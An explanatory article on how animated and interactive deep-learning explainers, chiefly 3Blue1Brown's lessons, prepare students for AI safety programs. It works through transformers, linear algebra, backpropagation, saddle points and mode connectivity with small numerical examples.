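# Interactive visual explainers of deep learning as preparation for AI safety study

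## What the explainers are and who assigns them to safety students

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior comes mostly from numbers that a training procedure adjusts, instead of from rules that a programmer writes. They underlie nearly all current AI, including language models such as ChatGPT. Explainers are videos, articles and web tools that teach how neural networks work, usually to people who have not yet studied the mathematics or written the code. Many people who go into AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, first learn how a network works from an explainer.

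The most widely known explainers are animated lessons. Grant Sanderson and Justin Sun's *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs* (2024), the text version of a video, shows a sentence split into pieces, each piece turned into a list of numbers, and each list represented by an arrow in three-dimensional space. Viewers watch a lesson in which Sanderson chooses every example.

An interactive article lets the reader control some of its figures. Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017), published in the now inactive online journal Distill, opens with a figure and two sliders that set how a training procedure moves. Dragging a slider redraws the path, so the reader can immediately try out a claim in the text. This kind of text is called an explorable explanation. A live visualizer goes further and runs an actual model. For example, Transformer Explainer runs the small language model GPT-2 in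 the browser on any sentence the user types.

These formats differ in what a student can check. A student watching an animation has to trust that the example is typical. A slider lets them test the claim, but only on the toy problem the author picked. With a visualizer, they can type in their own sentence and may find that the model does something the explanation did not lead them to expect.

### The 3Blue1Brown lessons

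3Blue1Brown is Sanderson's channel and website for animated mathematics lessons. The dates below come from the index of its *Neural Networks* series and the lesson pages for *Reinventing Entropy* (2026) and *But what is Cross-Entropy?* (2026).

| Date | Lesson | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 5, 2017 | But what is a Neural Network? | A network that recognizes handwritten digits |
| Oct 16, 2017 | Gradient descent, how neural networks learn | Training |
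| Oct 16, 2017 | Analyzing our neural network | The digit network after training |
| Nov 3, 2017 | What is backpropagation really doing? | How training finds the adjustments |
| Nov 3, 2017 | Backpropagation calculus | The same, in formulas |
| Apr 1, 2024 | But what is a GPT? (now Transformers, the tech behind LLMs) | Overall structure of a language model, word vectors |
| Apr 7, 2024 | Visualizing Attention, a Transformer's Heart | Attention |
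| Aug 31, 2024 | How might LLMs store facts | The layers that may hold facts |
| Nov 20, 2024 | Large Language Models explained briefly | Short introduction for newcomers |
| Jun 7, 2026 | Reinventing Entropy | Information theory |
| Jul 16, 2026 | But what is Cross-Entropy? | The measure of error in language-model training |

The first lesson on language models came out more than six years after the digit lessons. A student who takes the series in order learns how training works on a small image classifier and must then apply the idea to a very different and far larger network.

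The 2026 lessons fill a gap in the coverage of training. In the newsletter post that accompanied *Reinventing Entropy*, Sanderson recalls planning a single lesson on cross-entropy and why developers use it to train language models. Cross-entropy takes one line of training code, but explaining why it is the right choice grew into a planned three-part series.

### Which safety programs assign them

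The clearest evidence comes from an MIT reading group on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), which has a preparatory page called *Week 0*. The organizers want participants to be able to explain at a high level how neural networks are trained and to describe the basic architecture of a transformer, the network design behind current language models. The main resource is chapters 1 to 6 of the 3Blue1Brown series, about two hours of video, and the organizers call a solid understanding of it "fully sufficient." Everything else is optional, including a two-and-a-half-hour video in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy builds a tiny network in code. The assignment ends with chapter 6, on attention, and leaves out the next chapter, on how a model might store facts.

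BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses on AI safety, has a similar threshold. It says applicants to its 30-hour course, *Technical AI Safety*, should know the basics of how developers train and fine-tune language models, that data, algorithms and computing power drive progress in AI, and that networks improve through repeated small adjustments, a method called gradient descent. Anyone who lacks this knowledge can take AI Foundations, a two-hour course for people with no technical background beyond high school math.

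The current requirement describes what students should know but doesn't prescribe a video. Other BlueDot syllabuses are more specific. The first unit of its alignment course, *Unit 1: AI and the years ahead*, and that of its 2023 governance course, *Unit 1: Introduction to Machine Learning*, both list "But what is a neural network?" and "Gradient descent, how neural networks learn," the exact titles of 3Blue1Brown's first two lessons. BlueDot says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, but that figure covers all its courses, so it indicates the possible audience rather than the number of viewers.

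Both organizations want students who can follow an argument about AI systems and join a discussion. The MIT organizers write that they aim for conceptual understanding "rather than hands-on expertise." BlueDot has a more ambitious goal for AI Foundations, which is that students understand enough to evaluate how robust safety techniques are. Two hours may be enough to see what a technique is supposed to do, but it seems short for learning to judge robustness, which usually requires knowing in some detail what happens inside the model.

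Programs that train research engineers require different preparation. Neel Nanda and Jess Smith wrote *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites* for people who want to work out which computations a trained network performs. They recommend 3Blue1Brown for linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, with the textbook *Linear Algebra Done Right* as the alternative. For neural networks, they recommend Karpathy's coding video instead. To test their understanding, students fill in a template notebook, without copying and pasting, until it passes the automatic checks and they have a working GPT-2. Nanda and Smith write that someone who can do this basically understands the transformer architecture in full. A note at the top of the guide now sends newcomers to a later one.

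ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, held its ninth round in London from October 5 to November 6, 2026, with about 30 places. The organizers looked for applicants who code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and the application included a coding assessment. They said they would give those admitted about eight hours of preparatory reading and exercises on PyTorch (the standard programming library for neural networks), einops (a tool for rearranging arrays of numbers) and linear algebra. The call for applicants mentions no explainer. The optional first week covers the fundamentals, and participants build their own GPT-2 in the second.

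Some safety programs have taught more of the background. ML Safety Scholars, an eight-week program from 2022, spent its first five weeks on machine learning and deep learning and its last three on safety. The organizers took the machine learning material from university courses at MIT and elsewhere, and students handed in exercises, labs and homework. This is far more preparation than a two-hour playlist, though the programs had different aims. Watching an explainer is reasonable preparation for a discussion group, but none of the engineering programs accepts it as evidence that someone can build or debug a model.

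### From text to prediction

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of steps called layers. In the simplest design, each layer is a row of neurons, and each neuron is a single number. To compute a neuron, the program multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and another number called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a neuron with inputs 0.5 and 1, weights 2 and −1, and bias 0.5 has a total of 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If the second input rises to 2, the total drops to −0.5 and the neuron's value is 0. Extra layers are useful only because of the nonlinear function, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

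Weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the user types, while the neuron values change with every input. Beginners easily mix the two up, which is why Sanderson and Sun draw parameters in blue and red and the data passing through in grey.

Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are. Gradient descent repeatedly changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. BlueDot's course pages use the term "reward function" instead, which can confuse a student who moves on to other material. A language model learns to predict text by lowering a loss. Rewards, which training increases, are used in reinforcement learning, a later stage in making a chatbot.

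A transformer that works on language first has to turn the text into numbers. The program splits the text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. "The capital of France is" becomes five tokens. The program then uses a table to look up each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. In GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, the table covers 50,257 tokens and each embedding has 12,288 numbers. The table therefore has 617,558,016 parameters, only about a third of one percent of the model's 175 billion. At this point "capital" has the same embedding whether the text is about cities or money, although the model also adds information about the token's position.

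The five vectors pass through layers that alternate between two types. In an attention layer, units called attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one, weighted by relevance. At the word "is", a head can bring in information from "France" and "capital". A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately, using two matrix products with a nonlinear function between them. Sanderson and Sun compare this to asking each vector a long list of questions and updating it according to the answers.

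Neither type of layer replaces the vector it receives. It computes a change and adds it. Interpretability researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream, and for any one position its final state is a plain sum:

final vector = embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

GPT-3 has 96 layers of each type, so this sum has 192 terms after the embedding. Sanderson and Sun convey the same idea without the name when they describe a vector that starts out as "king" and that the layers gradually pull toward one particular Scottish king. For research the sum is convenient, because it allows someone to ask how much a single layer contributed to the model's answer. (Real models also rescale the vector along the way, which makes the accounting less clean.)

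To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position, the one above "is", by another matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with invented scores of 4 for "Paris", 2 for "the" and 1 for "Lyon". The powers would be 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities would be 84.4, 11.4 and 4.2 percent.

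The loss for one prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.17 if the text continues with "Paris" and 2.17 if it continues with "the", in which case gradient descent will make "the" a little more likely next time. To write a longer text, the program draws one token from the probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again.

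### Can the student predict what the network does?

Students can find an explanation clear and still be unable to say what will happen when something changes, so a better test is whether they can use it to predict what a real network will do.

The explanation of softmax passes this test. Many programs have a temperature setting, which divides all the scores before softmax is applied. A student who has followed the arithmetic can work out that a temperature of 2 turns the scores above into 2, 1 and 0.5, and that "Paris" falls from 84 to 63 percent while the order of the three tokens stays the same. The student can confirm the general pattern on any model with a temperature setting.

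A looser explanation can mislead the student. In *Large Language Models explained briefly* (2024), Sanderson and Sun describe attention as an operation that refines the meaning of each word according to the context around it. A student might therefore expect that changing "France" to "Italy" in the example also changes the vector at "capital". In GPT-2 that vector stays the same because, as Nanda and Smith point out, each token receives information only from the tokens before it. The full lesson on attention covers this rule, but a student who stopped at the short introduction would have no reason to doubt the wrong prediction.

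Other questions require more than a description of the architecture. Sanderson and Sun explain that researchers design the steps, but the specific behavior emerges from how training sets hundreds of billions of parameters, which makes it very hard to understand why a model makes a given prediction. The steps above show that an attention head could carry information from "France" to the last position. It takes an experiment on a particular model to find out whether one does, and which one, because that depends on the model's trained parameters.

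## Linear algebra and calculus videos as mathematical preparation

Nearly every step in a transformer multiplies a vector by a matrix (a rectangular grid of numbers), and training depends on derivatives, which measure how strongly one quantity responds to a small change in another. Anyone who wants to work out how a trained model functions needs to understand both well. Sanderson made most of the linear algebra series that Nanda and Smith recommend, and a companion series on calculus, before his first lesson on neural networks.

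### What the two series teach

3Blue1Brown's *Linear Algebra* has 16 chapters, 14 of them from August and September 2016. They run from vectors and matrices through determinants and dot products to change of basis, eigenvectors and abstract vector spaces. In 3Blue1Brown's *Essence of linear algebra preview*, Sanderson complains that many students can compute with matrices without knowing what the results represent. He argues that geometric understanding helps people choose the right tool and interpret the answer, while numeric understanding lets them carry out the computation. The series focuses on geometric understanding and leaves out much of the subject.

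Chapter 3, *Linear transformations and matrices* (Sanderson, Bruns and colleagues, 2016), presents the central idea of the series by treating a matrix as a movement of space. Points of the plane move to new positions, but straight lines stay straight and the origin stays fixed. Grid lines therefore stay parallel and evenly spaced, so knowing where the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) land is enough to work out where every other vector lands. These two vectors form a basis, a set of vectors that can be scaled and added to produce every other vector in exactly one way. The columns of the matrix are the coordinates where the two basis vectors land.

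In the lesson's example, the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) land on (1, −2) and (3, 0). The vector (−1, 2) equals −1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1), so it lands on −1 × (1, −2) + 2 × (3, 0) = (5, 2). Students who learned matrix multiplication as a rule about rows and columns can see from this calculation why the rule has that form.

The index of the calculus series, 3Blue1Brown's *Visual introductions to the core ideas of derivatives, integrals, limits and more*, lists 15 lessons from April and May 2017 and one from a year later. 3Blue1Brown's *The paradox of the derivative* uses a car as its main example. A speedometer can work out speed from the distance the car covers in a very short time, say 0.01 seconds. If the car has gone t³ meters after t seconds, it covers 0.120601 meters between 2 and 2.01 seconds, which is an average of 12.0601 meters per second. Over a time step dt starting at t = 2,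 the average speed is 12 + 6dt + dt². As dt approaches zero, this approaches 12, which is the derivative at t = 2.

Most courses picture the derivative as the slope of a graph. In *The other way to visualize derivatives*, Sanderson and Verma (2018) prefer to define it as a function's sensitivity to small changes in its input. Under x², for example, points close to 3 spread out by a factor of about 6, while points close to −2 spread out by a factor of about 4 and reverse their order. This picture is more useful preparation for neural networks than the slope, because nobody can draw the graph of a loss that depends on billions of parameters, but one can still ask how much the loss changes when one parameter changes slightly.

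### What interpretability research requires

Nanda and Smith keep their list of mathematics short because they think people greatly overestimate how much the work requires. They mark some of the linear algebra as a bonus. The table matches their list to Sanderson's lessons.

| Topic in the guide | Where 3Blue1Brown teaches it |
|---|---|
| Basis | Linear algebra, chapter 2 |
| Change of basis | Linear algebra, chapter 13 |
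| A vector space as a geometric object with no built-in basis | Linear algebra, chapters 13 and 16 |
| A matrix as a linear map between spaces | Linear algebra, chapters 3 and 8 |
| Eigenvalues and eigenvectors (bonus) | Linear algebra, chapters 14 and 15 |
| Orthonormal matrices (bonus) | No chapter of their own |
| Singular value decomposition (bonus) | No chapter |
| Chain rule | Calculus, chapter 5 |
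| Gradients | No chapter in either series |
| Intuition for backpropagation | The 2017 neural network lessons |
| Probability: distributions, log likelihood, central limit theorem | No chapter in either series |

Each of the four core linear algebra topics has a lesson. Chapter 9, on dot products, also belongs in the preparation even though the guide doesn't list it, because the weighted sum in a neuron is a dot product. Students in a hurry can skip chapters 10 to 12, on cross products and Cramer's rule. The gaps are mostly in the bonus topics and in multivariable calculus.

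### One vector in two coordinate systems

The least familiar item on the list is probably the claim that a vector space has no built-in basis. In 3Blue1Brown's *Change of basis*, Sanderson says that "Space itself has no intrinsic grid" and explains this with a friend called Jennifer, who describes the same plane with her own basis vectors. In ordinary coordinates, hers are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). The vector (3, 2) in ordinary coordinates is (5/3, 1/3) in Jennifer's, because 5/3 × (2, 1) + 1/3 × (−1, 1) = (3, 2). Both pairs of numbers describe the same arrow.

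Now suppose a layer uses only the first ordinary coordinate of this vector. Its weights are (1, 0), and its result is 1 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 3. The layer can get the same result from Jennifer's coordinates if its weights change to (2, −1), since 2 × 5/3 − 1 × 1/3 = 3. It now uses both coordinates, so someone who inspected only this second version would have no reason to single out either one.

The residual stream, a transformer's running vector, has this freedom too. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) sets out the algebra. Write the residual vector as a row h, let W be a matrix that the next layer applies to it, and let Q be a rotation with reverse Qᵀ. If h becomes hQ and W becomes QᵀW, then

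(hQ)(QᵀW) = hW

because a rotation followed by its reverse does nothing. Every coordinate may have changed, yet the layer computes the same thing. A numerical check in the paper confirmed this to about 14 decimal places, and also confirmed that rotating the vector without adjusting the matrices changes the function.

Jennifer's basis would not work for a whole transformer, because the model also rescales the vector according to its length. The vector (3, 2) has length 3.61, but a program that treated her coordinates for it as ordinary ones would get 1.70. Rotations preserve length, which is why Nanda and Smith want students to know how an orthonormal basis, whose vectors are perpendicular and have length one, differs from other bases. *ARO* (2026) explains that with RMSNorm, a common form of rescaling, a rotation leaves the model's output exactly unchanged as long as the same rotation applies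 to the embeddings, all the layers and the final output matrix.

So coordinate 7 of the residual stream may not mean anything on its own. The architecture gives it no special role, and a different set of parameters could spread its contents over all the other coordinates without changing the model's predictions.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that some coordinates in trained models have statistics that differ systematically from the rest. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) attributes these differences to Adam, a widely used training algorithm. Adam scales its step for each parameter separately, so its results depend on the choice of axes. But unusual statistics alone don't show that a coordinate represents anything a person would recognize.

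*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers with the same architecture but different random starting points learn the same function in rotated coordinates. If so, coordinate 7 in one model need not correspond to coordinate 7 in another, which complicates comparisons between them. The experiments used a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70m, a small language model, so this is still a guess for large models.

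In an MLP layer, by contrast, the choice of axes matters, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. ReLU turns (3, −4) into (3, 0). On a rotated grid whose first axis points along that vector, the same vector has coordinates (5, 0), and ReLU leaves it unchanged. It is therefore at least reasonable to ask what neuron 7 responds to.

### A matrix that discards a direction

Some matrices flatten space. For example, the matrix with columns (3, 1) and (6, 2) sends every input to the line through the origin and (3, 1), because its second column is twice its first. An input (x, y) goes to (x + 2y) × (3, 1). The inputs (3, 1) and (5, 0) both go to (15, 5), since x + 2y = 5 for each. Their difference is (2, −1), which the matrix sends to zero.

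3Blue1Brown's *Inverse matrices, column space, and null space* defines the rank of a matrix as the number of dimensions in its output and the null space as the set of inputs that map to zero. In this example, the rank is one and the null space is the line through (2, −1). Stanford University's lecture slides *Rank of a matrix* add that each input dimension either maps to zero or reaches the output. Here, there is one of each.

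The output (15, 5) alone isn't enough to determine whether the input was (3, 1) or (5, 0). A transformer doesn't necessarily lose this information, because the layer adds its output to the residual stream, and the original vector is still part of the sum. But a researcher who knows the layer's null space can predict that changing the input along (2, −1), the difference between those two inputs, won't change the layer's output.

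The example also shows how low-rank factorization works. The matrix in effect computes one number, x + 2y, and then multiplies the vector (3, 1) by it. Larger matrices can work the same way, computing a few numbers instead of one. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but if its rank is 10, it can be replaced by a 1,000 × 10 matrix and a 10 × 1,000 matrix, which have 20,000 entries in total. Attention heads rely on this factorization to reduce the number of parameters they need.

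The standard tool for finding such structure is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). In the SVD of the matrix above, the input direction (1, 2) is stretched by √50, or about 7.07, and turned to point along (3, 1). The perpendicular input direction, (2, −1), is stretched by zero. In a real weight matrix few stretches are exactly zero, so the researcher has to decide which are small enough to ignore. A student who has only watched the series will know what rank is, but won't know how to find the directions that a large matrix nearly discards.

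Gradients are the more serious gap, because the guide lists them among the basics. The gradient consists of the loss's derivatives with respect to all the parameters, and for a weight matrix these form a grid of the same shape. Suppose the input to a layer is (1, 2), and the loss's derivatives with respect to the layer's two outputs are 3 and 1. A small change to the weight linking the second input to the first output changes that output by 2 times as much, and the loss by 3 × 2 = 6 times as much. Repeating this for all four weights gives the rows (3, 6) and (1, 2), which form the rank-1 matrix from before, and a weight matrix's gradient from one input vector never has a rank above 1.

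The calculus series is almost entirely about functions of one variable. Sanderson mentions in *About* that he earlier made videos, articles and exercises for Khan Academy, mainly on multivariable calculus, where students normally meet gradients. For a fuller treatment of rank, Gilbert Strang at MIT has a talk on the four subspaces of every matrix and why its row and column ranks are equal. *Linear Algebra Done Right*, the guide's alternative to the videos, covers the SVD, but it is an abstract textbook for readers who have already done some linear algebra.

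### Where two- and three-dimensional pictures fail

The algebra above works the same way in 12,288 dimensions, the size of a GPT-3 embedding, as in two. But intuitions about size and distance do not carry over, and the drawings encourage them. In *Grant Sanderson*, a 2020 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Sanderson says he values pictures because they force the teacher to choose a concrete example, but the example on screen always has two or three dimensions.

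A well-known puzzle shows how intuition from two and three dimensions can fail in higher ones. A square reaches from −2 to 2 in both directions, with a circle of radius 1 in each quarter. A small circle at the center that just touches the other four has radius √2 − 1, or 0.41. In a cube with eight spheres, the central sphere has radius √3 − 1, or 0.73. In n dimensions the radius is √n − 1, so in ten dimensions it is 2.16. The walls are still only 2 away from the center, so the inner sphere sticks out of the box. Sanderson covers this puzzle in 3Blue1Brown's *Thinking outside the 10-dimensional box* (2017), a video that belongs to neither series.

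A ball's volume also becomes more concentrated near its surface as the number of dimensions increases. The outermost 1 percent of a disk's radius contains 2 percent of its area. In 100 dimensions, the outermost 1 percent of a ball's radius contains 63 percent of its volume, and in 12,288 dimensions it contains practically all.

Distances between random vectors become nearly equal in high dimensions. If every coordinate of a vector is a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, two such vectors in the plane are on average 1.8 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.9, so some pairs are close and others far apart. In 12,288 dimensions, the average distance is 156.8 and the standard deviation is only 1.0.

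Angles behave similarly. Two random directions come within one degree of perpendicular about 1 percent of the time in the plane and about 95 percent of the time in 12,288 dimensions. A model may use this to store more features than it has dimensions. It also makes drawings an unreliable guide to a common measure of similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to 84 degrees, which looks like no relationship in a drawing, but for random directions in 12,288 dimensions it is 11 standard deviations from zero. Vectors from a trained model are not random and often crowd into fewer directions, so it is safer to compare a cosine with those between other vectors from the same model.

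Flattening the space for a plot doesn't solve the problem. In 12,288 dimensions, projecting a vector onto three random axes typically keeps about 1/64 of its length. Better methods choose the axes that preserve the most variation, but two points that appear close together on the screen may still be far apart in the original space.

### Watching compared with solving problems

Sanderson doesn't think watching is enough. In 3Blue1Brown's *Recommendations* (2020), he describes videos and books as the easiest way into new mathematics, but says there is "no substitute for practice" for lasting understanding and points readers to sites with problems to solve. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that people who teach themselves often do themselves harm by skipping calculations they consider incidental. Working through a calculation may show that a quantity decays because of a particular square root,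 which someone who read only the final result would miss. He considers using a notebook and pencil part of reading. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he advised doing a couple of a textbook chapter's exercises before calling it finished.

The videos deliberately leave out much of this work. At the start of the chapter on rank, 3Blue1Brown warns that it won't cover how to compute anything it describes. Leaving this out is sensible if the student does the computing elsewhere.

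In a LessWrong thread, *What exercises go best with 3 blue 1 brown's linear algebra*, a learner called Raemon found the videos better than other introductions but said they had too few exercises to check whether the ideas had sunk in. Khan Academy and Brilliant had exercises, but they used a different order and different terms, and Raemon gave up after switching back and forth. According to a later reply, 3Blue1Brown has since built interactive exercises into the written lessons. In *Linear Algebra Intuition For Machine Learning*, Chitrakar (2026) recalls memorizing as an undergraduate that a matrix is invertible when its determinant is not zero. The 3Blue1Brown series made him realize that he understood neither term.

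Bos and Wigmans (2025) showed 3Blue1Brown's calculus videos to university students in two sessions of about 20 people each, with tests before and after, and reported the results in *Dynamic Visualization in Animated Mathematics Videos*. The students learned from the animations but often overestimated how effective the animations were. Those who recognized what a visual was supposed to teach tended to learn more, and visuals without a clear goal could hinder learning. Tests before and after can't show whether a textbook would have worked as well, and the participants were calculus students, not people preparing for interpretability research. Still, the overestimation is a good reason for self-taught students to test themselves.

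Nanda and Smith suggest working through roughly the first third of a set of 100 exercises for NumPy, the Python library for arrays of numbers, preferably using PyTorch instead. They also advise against learning every optional skill first. A student who knows the core topics can start on research problems and learn the singular value decomposition (SVD) when a problem requires it.

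## Gradient descent and backpropagation in the digit-recognition lessons

The 2017 lessons use one small network that recognizes handwritten digits to explain training. A student can account for every parameter in the network, and the only calculus needed is the chain rule and the gradient.

### The network and its 13,002 parameters

In 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, the network takes in a 28 × 28 pixel grayscale image as 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. The next two layers have 16 neurons each and are called hidden layers because they lie between the input and the output. The last layer has ten neurons, one per digit, and the network's answer is the digit whose neuron has the highest value. Each neuron in the hidden and output layers has one weight for every value in the layer before it, plus a bias.

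| Connection | Weights | Biases |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels to first hidden layer | 784 × 16 = 12,544 | 16 |
| First to second hidden layer | 16 × 16 = 256 | 16 |
| Second hidden layer to outputs | 16 × 10 = 160 | 10 |
| Total | 12,960 | 42 |

The network has 13,002 parameters, over 96 percent of them between the pixels and the first hidden layer. Sanderson chose 16 neurons for each hidden layer because that number fit on the screen.

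### The cost and the downhill step

Training begins with random parameters, so the first outputs are useless. 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* measures their error with a cost, also called the loss. For one image, the cost is the sum of the squared differences between the ten outputs and their targets, which are 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest. If the image is a 3 and the outputs are 0.6 for "3", 0.3 for "8" and 0 for the others, the cost is (1 − 0.6)² + 0.3² = 0.25. The full cost is the average over tens of thousands of training images. These images stay the same, so the full cost depends only on the network's 13,002 parameters.

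The gradient points in the direction in which the cost rises fastest, so gradient descent moves the opposite way:

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

The number η (eta) is the learning rate, or step size. The lesson illustrates this with a ball rolling down a hill, first on a curve and then on a surface above a plane.

### Backpropagation by hand

One could estimate the gradient by nudging each parameter separately and running the network again, but that would take 13,002 extra runs per image. Backpropagation finds all the derivatives with one run forward and one pass back. Sanderson and Pullen (2017), in *Backpropagation calculus*, demonstrate it on a chain with one neuron per layer. An even smaller chain, with two weights and no biases, is enough to show the method:

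y = w2 · relu(w1 · x)

Let x = 1, w1 = 2 and w2 = 3, and let the target be 5. Going forward, the hidden neuron is relu(2) = 2 and the output is y = 3 × 2 = 6. The loss is (6 − 5)² = 1. The chain rule then runs from the output backwards:

1. The loss's derivative with respect to y is 2 × (6 − 5) = 2.
2. A small change to w2 changes y by 2 times as much, because the hidden neuron is 2. The gradient for w2 is 2 × 2 = 4.
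3. A small change to the hidden neuron changes y by 3 times as much, so the derivative there is 2 × 3 = 6.
4. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and x is 1, so the gradient for w1 is 6 × 1 × 1 = 6.

As a check, raising w1 by 0.001 to 2.001 raises the loss to about 1.006, an increase 6 times as large as the change in w1. In a deeper network, the algorithm would reuse the derivative of 6 at the hidden neuron to compute the derivatives for the layer before it, which is why one backward pass is enough. Where a neuron feeds several others, the algorithm adds the contributions from all the paths.

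A step of size 0.01 changes w1 to 1.94 and w2 to 2.96. The output becomes 5.74 and the loss 0.55. Based on the gradient alone, the loss should have dropped by 0.01 × (6² + 4²) = 0.52, to 0.48. It dropped a little less because this estimate is exact only for vanishingly small changes. With a step of 0.1, the output would overshoot to 3.64 and the loss would rise to 1.85.

### What carries over to larger models

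The most useful lesson here is that the training images shape the network only through the loss, since nobody writes rules for recognizing a digit. Anything the loss doesn't measure has no direct influence on the result. The trained network in 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* classifies about 96 percent of new digit images correctly, but it also confidently labels random noise, which never contributed to the loss, as a 5. The same reasoning applies to language models, although their loss is cross-entropy instead of squared error.

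The digit network is out of date in putting each weighted sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The sigmoid's slope is never above 0.25, and at a weighted sum of 10 it is only about 0.00005. Backpropagation multiplies by these slopes, so a few neurons with slopes near zero can leave the earlier layers with almost no gradient. 3Blue1Brown explains in a postscript that developers have mostly switched to ReLU for this reason, but overstates its advantage by adding that changing the weights always gives useful feedback with ReLU. If w1 were −2 in the example, the hidden neuron would be 0, the loss would be 25 and both gradients would be 0, so training on that example would never change the weights.

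Developers also rarely use plain gradient descent. As 3Blue1Brown's *What is backpropagation really doing?* explains, they shuffle the training data into mini-batches of perhaps 100 examples and take a step after each batch, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step is less accurate but takes far less computation. The lesson doesn't cover Adam, which scales each parameter's step separately and builds up momentum over successive steps. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) moved the parameters of an image generator and an image-text model a long way and then retrained them. Adam brought the loss back down, but SGD often failed to.

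### Saddle points

The image of a rolling ball makes getting stuck in a valley that isn't the lowest seem like the main danger. 3Blue1Brown points out that there are many valleys and no guarantee of reaching the lowest. Researchers long shared this worry, according to the survey *Model Merging* (2026), and students also seem to remember it. In the blog post *Think about local minima in thousands of dimensions* (2025), a learner recalls imagining a model stuck in a "false bottom" until a video by Welch Labs, another maker of animated lessons, corrected the picture. The video argues that gradient descent would have to get stuck in every dimension at once. If each of 13,002 directions independently had an even chance of curving upward, the probability that all of them did would be 1 in 2^13,002. This calculation offers only an intuition, because real curvatures aren't independent.

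In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin (2014) used results from statistical physics and experiments to argue that saddle points cause more difficulty than local minima. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. The high plateaus around saddle points can look like local minima.

The two-weight network has a saddle at w1 = w2 = 0. Both gradients are zero there and the loss is 25, but raising both weights together lowers the loss. If training starts with both weights at 0.01, the loss drops only to 24.7 after 30 steps of size 0.01, then falls below 1 about 33 steps later. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies the same situation in deep networks, where the saddle at the origin dominates early training if the initial weights are small.

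Larger networks have many more saddles, and *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains where they come from. If a network with one hidden neuron has reached the lowest loss one neuron allows, adding a second neuron with all its weights at zero leaves the function unchanged and the gradient at zero, even though using both neurons could lower the loss. Training can move from one such saddle to the next, with the loss flat near each saddle and dropping suddenly in between. After each drop, the network effectively uses more neurons (or more attention heads, in an attention layer). Larger initial weights can instead give the same architecture a smooth loss curve. The detailed analysis covers two-layer networks, so it is unclear how much of a large language model's training follows this pattern, but a flat stretch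 in a loss curve is still weak evidence that training has finished.

### Minima that connect

Picturing a loss surface as hills, with a ridge between any two valleys, can be misleading because minima can be connected. In the two-weight network, every pair of positive weights whose product is 5 has zero loss, so the minima form a continuous curve through (1, 5), (2, 2.5) and (5, 1). The midpoint of the straight line from (1, 5) to (5, 1) is (3, 3), where the output is 9 and the loss is 16. A plot of the loss along only that line would show two valleys separated by a ridge.

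Researchers have found such low-loss paths between separately trained networks, which is called mode connectivity, though the early evidence was weaker than it seemed. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, reexamined two methods from 2018. A bug in one had limited it to networks that were already close together. The other left peak losses of 0.5 to 1.5 over four runs on an image classifier, compared with about 2.3 for an untrained network and 0.01 for a well-trained one. Their method moves one network slightly toward the other, retrains it briefly and repeats this layer by layer. The highest loss along one of its paths was 0.006. For LeNet-5, a small network trained on the same digit images as in the lessons, they note that the loss often stays low even along a straight line.

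More recent work extends the result to other kinds of models. Yao and colleagues connected pairs of image generators and pairs of image-text models. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports a path with a loss below 0.0015 between two small models that add numbers modulo 97. These searches succeeded for particular pairs, so they don't prove that all minima connect.

Part of the explanation is that, as with rotations of the residual stream, many parameter settings produce the same outputs. Swapping two hidden neurons along with their weights changes no output. The 16 neurons in each of the digit network's two hidden layers can be arranged in about 21 trillion orders, which gives about 4 × 10²⁶ settings that behave identically. Other symmetries rescale the weights. For example, dividing w1 by 5 and multiplying w2 by 5 turns (5, 1) into (1, 5) without changing any output.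 Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, use the symmetries of transformers to align two models before drawing a straight line between them. For language models with 160 million parameters, the loss barely rises along the line, and for models with billions of parameters the loss barriers are small.

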